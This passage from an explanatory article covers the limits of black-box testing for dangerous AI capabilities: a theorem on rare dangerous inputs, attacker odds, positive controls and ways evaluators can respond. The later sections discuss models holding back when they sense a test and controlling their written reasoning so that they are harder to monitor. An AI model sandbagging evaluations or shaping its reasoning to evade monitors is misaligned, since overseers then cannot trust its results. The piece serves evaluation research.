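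The theorem concerns a model that receives $n$ yes-or-no bits, so there are $2^n$ possible inputs. The evaluator wants to count the inputs on which the model does the dangerous thing, to within an error of $M$. They may choose $T$ inputs in any way they like, including at random or in response to earlier results. If

$$T(2M+1)\leq\frac{2^n}{4}$$

no method can give a count that accurate with a probability of at least two thirds for every model in the class.

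The proof compares a model that is never dangerous with one that is dangerous on a randomly placed block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs. The condition ensures that the evaluator misses the block at least three quarters of the time. When that happens, every result is clean for both models, so the evaluator has to give both the same count of dangerous inputs. That count is off by more than $M$ for at least one of them, because no number is within $M$ of both zero and $2M+1$.

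There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. A million tests could still fail to distinguish a safe model from one with 275,000 dangerous inputs.

Drawing fresh inputs at random exposes a look-up table but doesn't solve this problem, because the dangerous inputs are so rare. Assuming that the model is simple doesn't help either. Wu and colleagues consider only models that a small circuit of logic gates can compute, and a small circuit can check whether an input falls within a block. They expect similar results for neural networks but haven't proved them.

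How worrying this is depends on whether attackers can search better than evaluators. In the example, only one input in four million is dangerous, so a lone attacker guessing at random would almost certainly fail. But if a thousand attackers each made 10,000 random attempts, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them would find a dangerous input, which they could then share. The evaluator's million tests would have a 22% chance of finding one.

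Evaluators can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways. If they care only about the average success rate, they can sample at random, since a million clean random tests put the upper bound on that rate at three in a million. If the set of inputs is small enough, they can test all of it. The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every model in the class. Evaluators with good reason to think that training rarely produces models with small isolated blocks of dangerous inputs can include that in a prior, though their conclusion will then depend on it.

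Knowing more about the model's structure can help even more. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which reports whether a chosen set of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Tests work well here because an error can't be confined to a few inputs. Nobody has shown anything comparable for dangerous abilities in language models.

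### How evaluators can respond

Better elicitation deals most directly with refusals and small computing budgets. An evaluator can report refusals separately from failed attempts, use a version of the model trained to comply, and plot the score against the computing budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a failure there is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. These methods don't help with dangerous uses that nobody knows how to turn into a probe.

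Positive controls test whether a battery can detect a capability, so they can reveal a shared cause of failure that nobody had thought of. They are less useful for showing that such causes are rare. If a battery detects the capability in 20 models known to have it, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a battery-wide failure is still 14%. It would take 299 models to lower the bound to 1%, at which point clean probes could divide the odds that a model has the capability by as much as 100. Repeated runs on one model don't count, because a cause that affects the whole battery would affect all of them.

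Randomly generated probes rule out memorisation, as in the multiplication example, but they represent only what the generator can produce. A generator of hacking tasks produces only the kinds of task its designers thought of, and a random sample can still miss a rare dangerous input.

Of these responses, only evidence from inside the model isn't a black-box test, so Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. This evidence may also become more necessary, because a model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide if the model can control what it writes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling their written reasoning, and took that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

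An internal measure could serve as the check in the earlier calculation, but the evaluator would need to know how often it detects a model that is holding back. The 80% in that example was hypothetical. Anthropic's 43% is the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test influenced a choice, and it doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded more often without that awareness. To find out, an evaluator could weaken the internal signal of being in a test, rerun the same probes and compare success rates. If the model succeeded more often, the earlier clean result would lose most of its value as evidence. Otherwise, that result would become stronger evidence, provided that the intervention had worked and hadn't damaged the ability itself. The evaluator could check for such damage with harmless tasks of similar difficulty.
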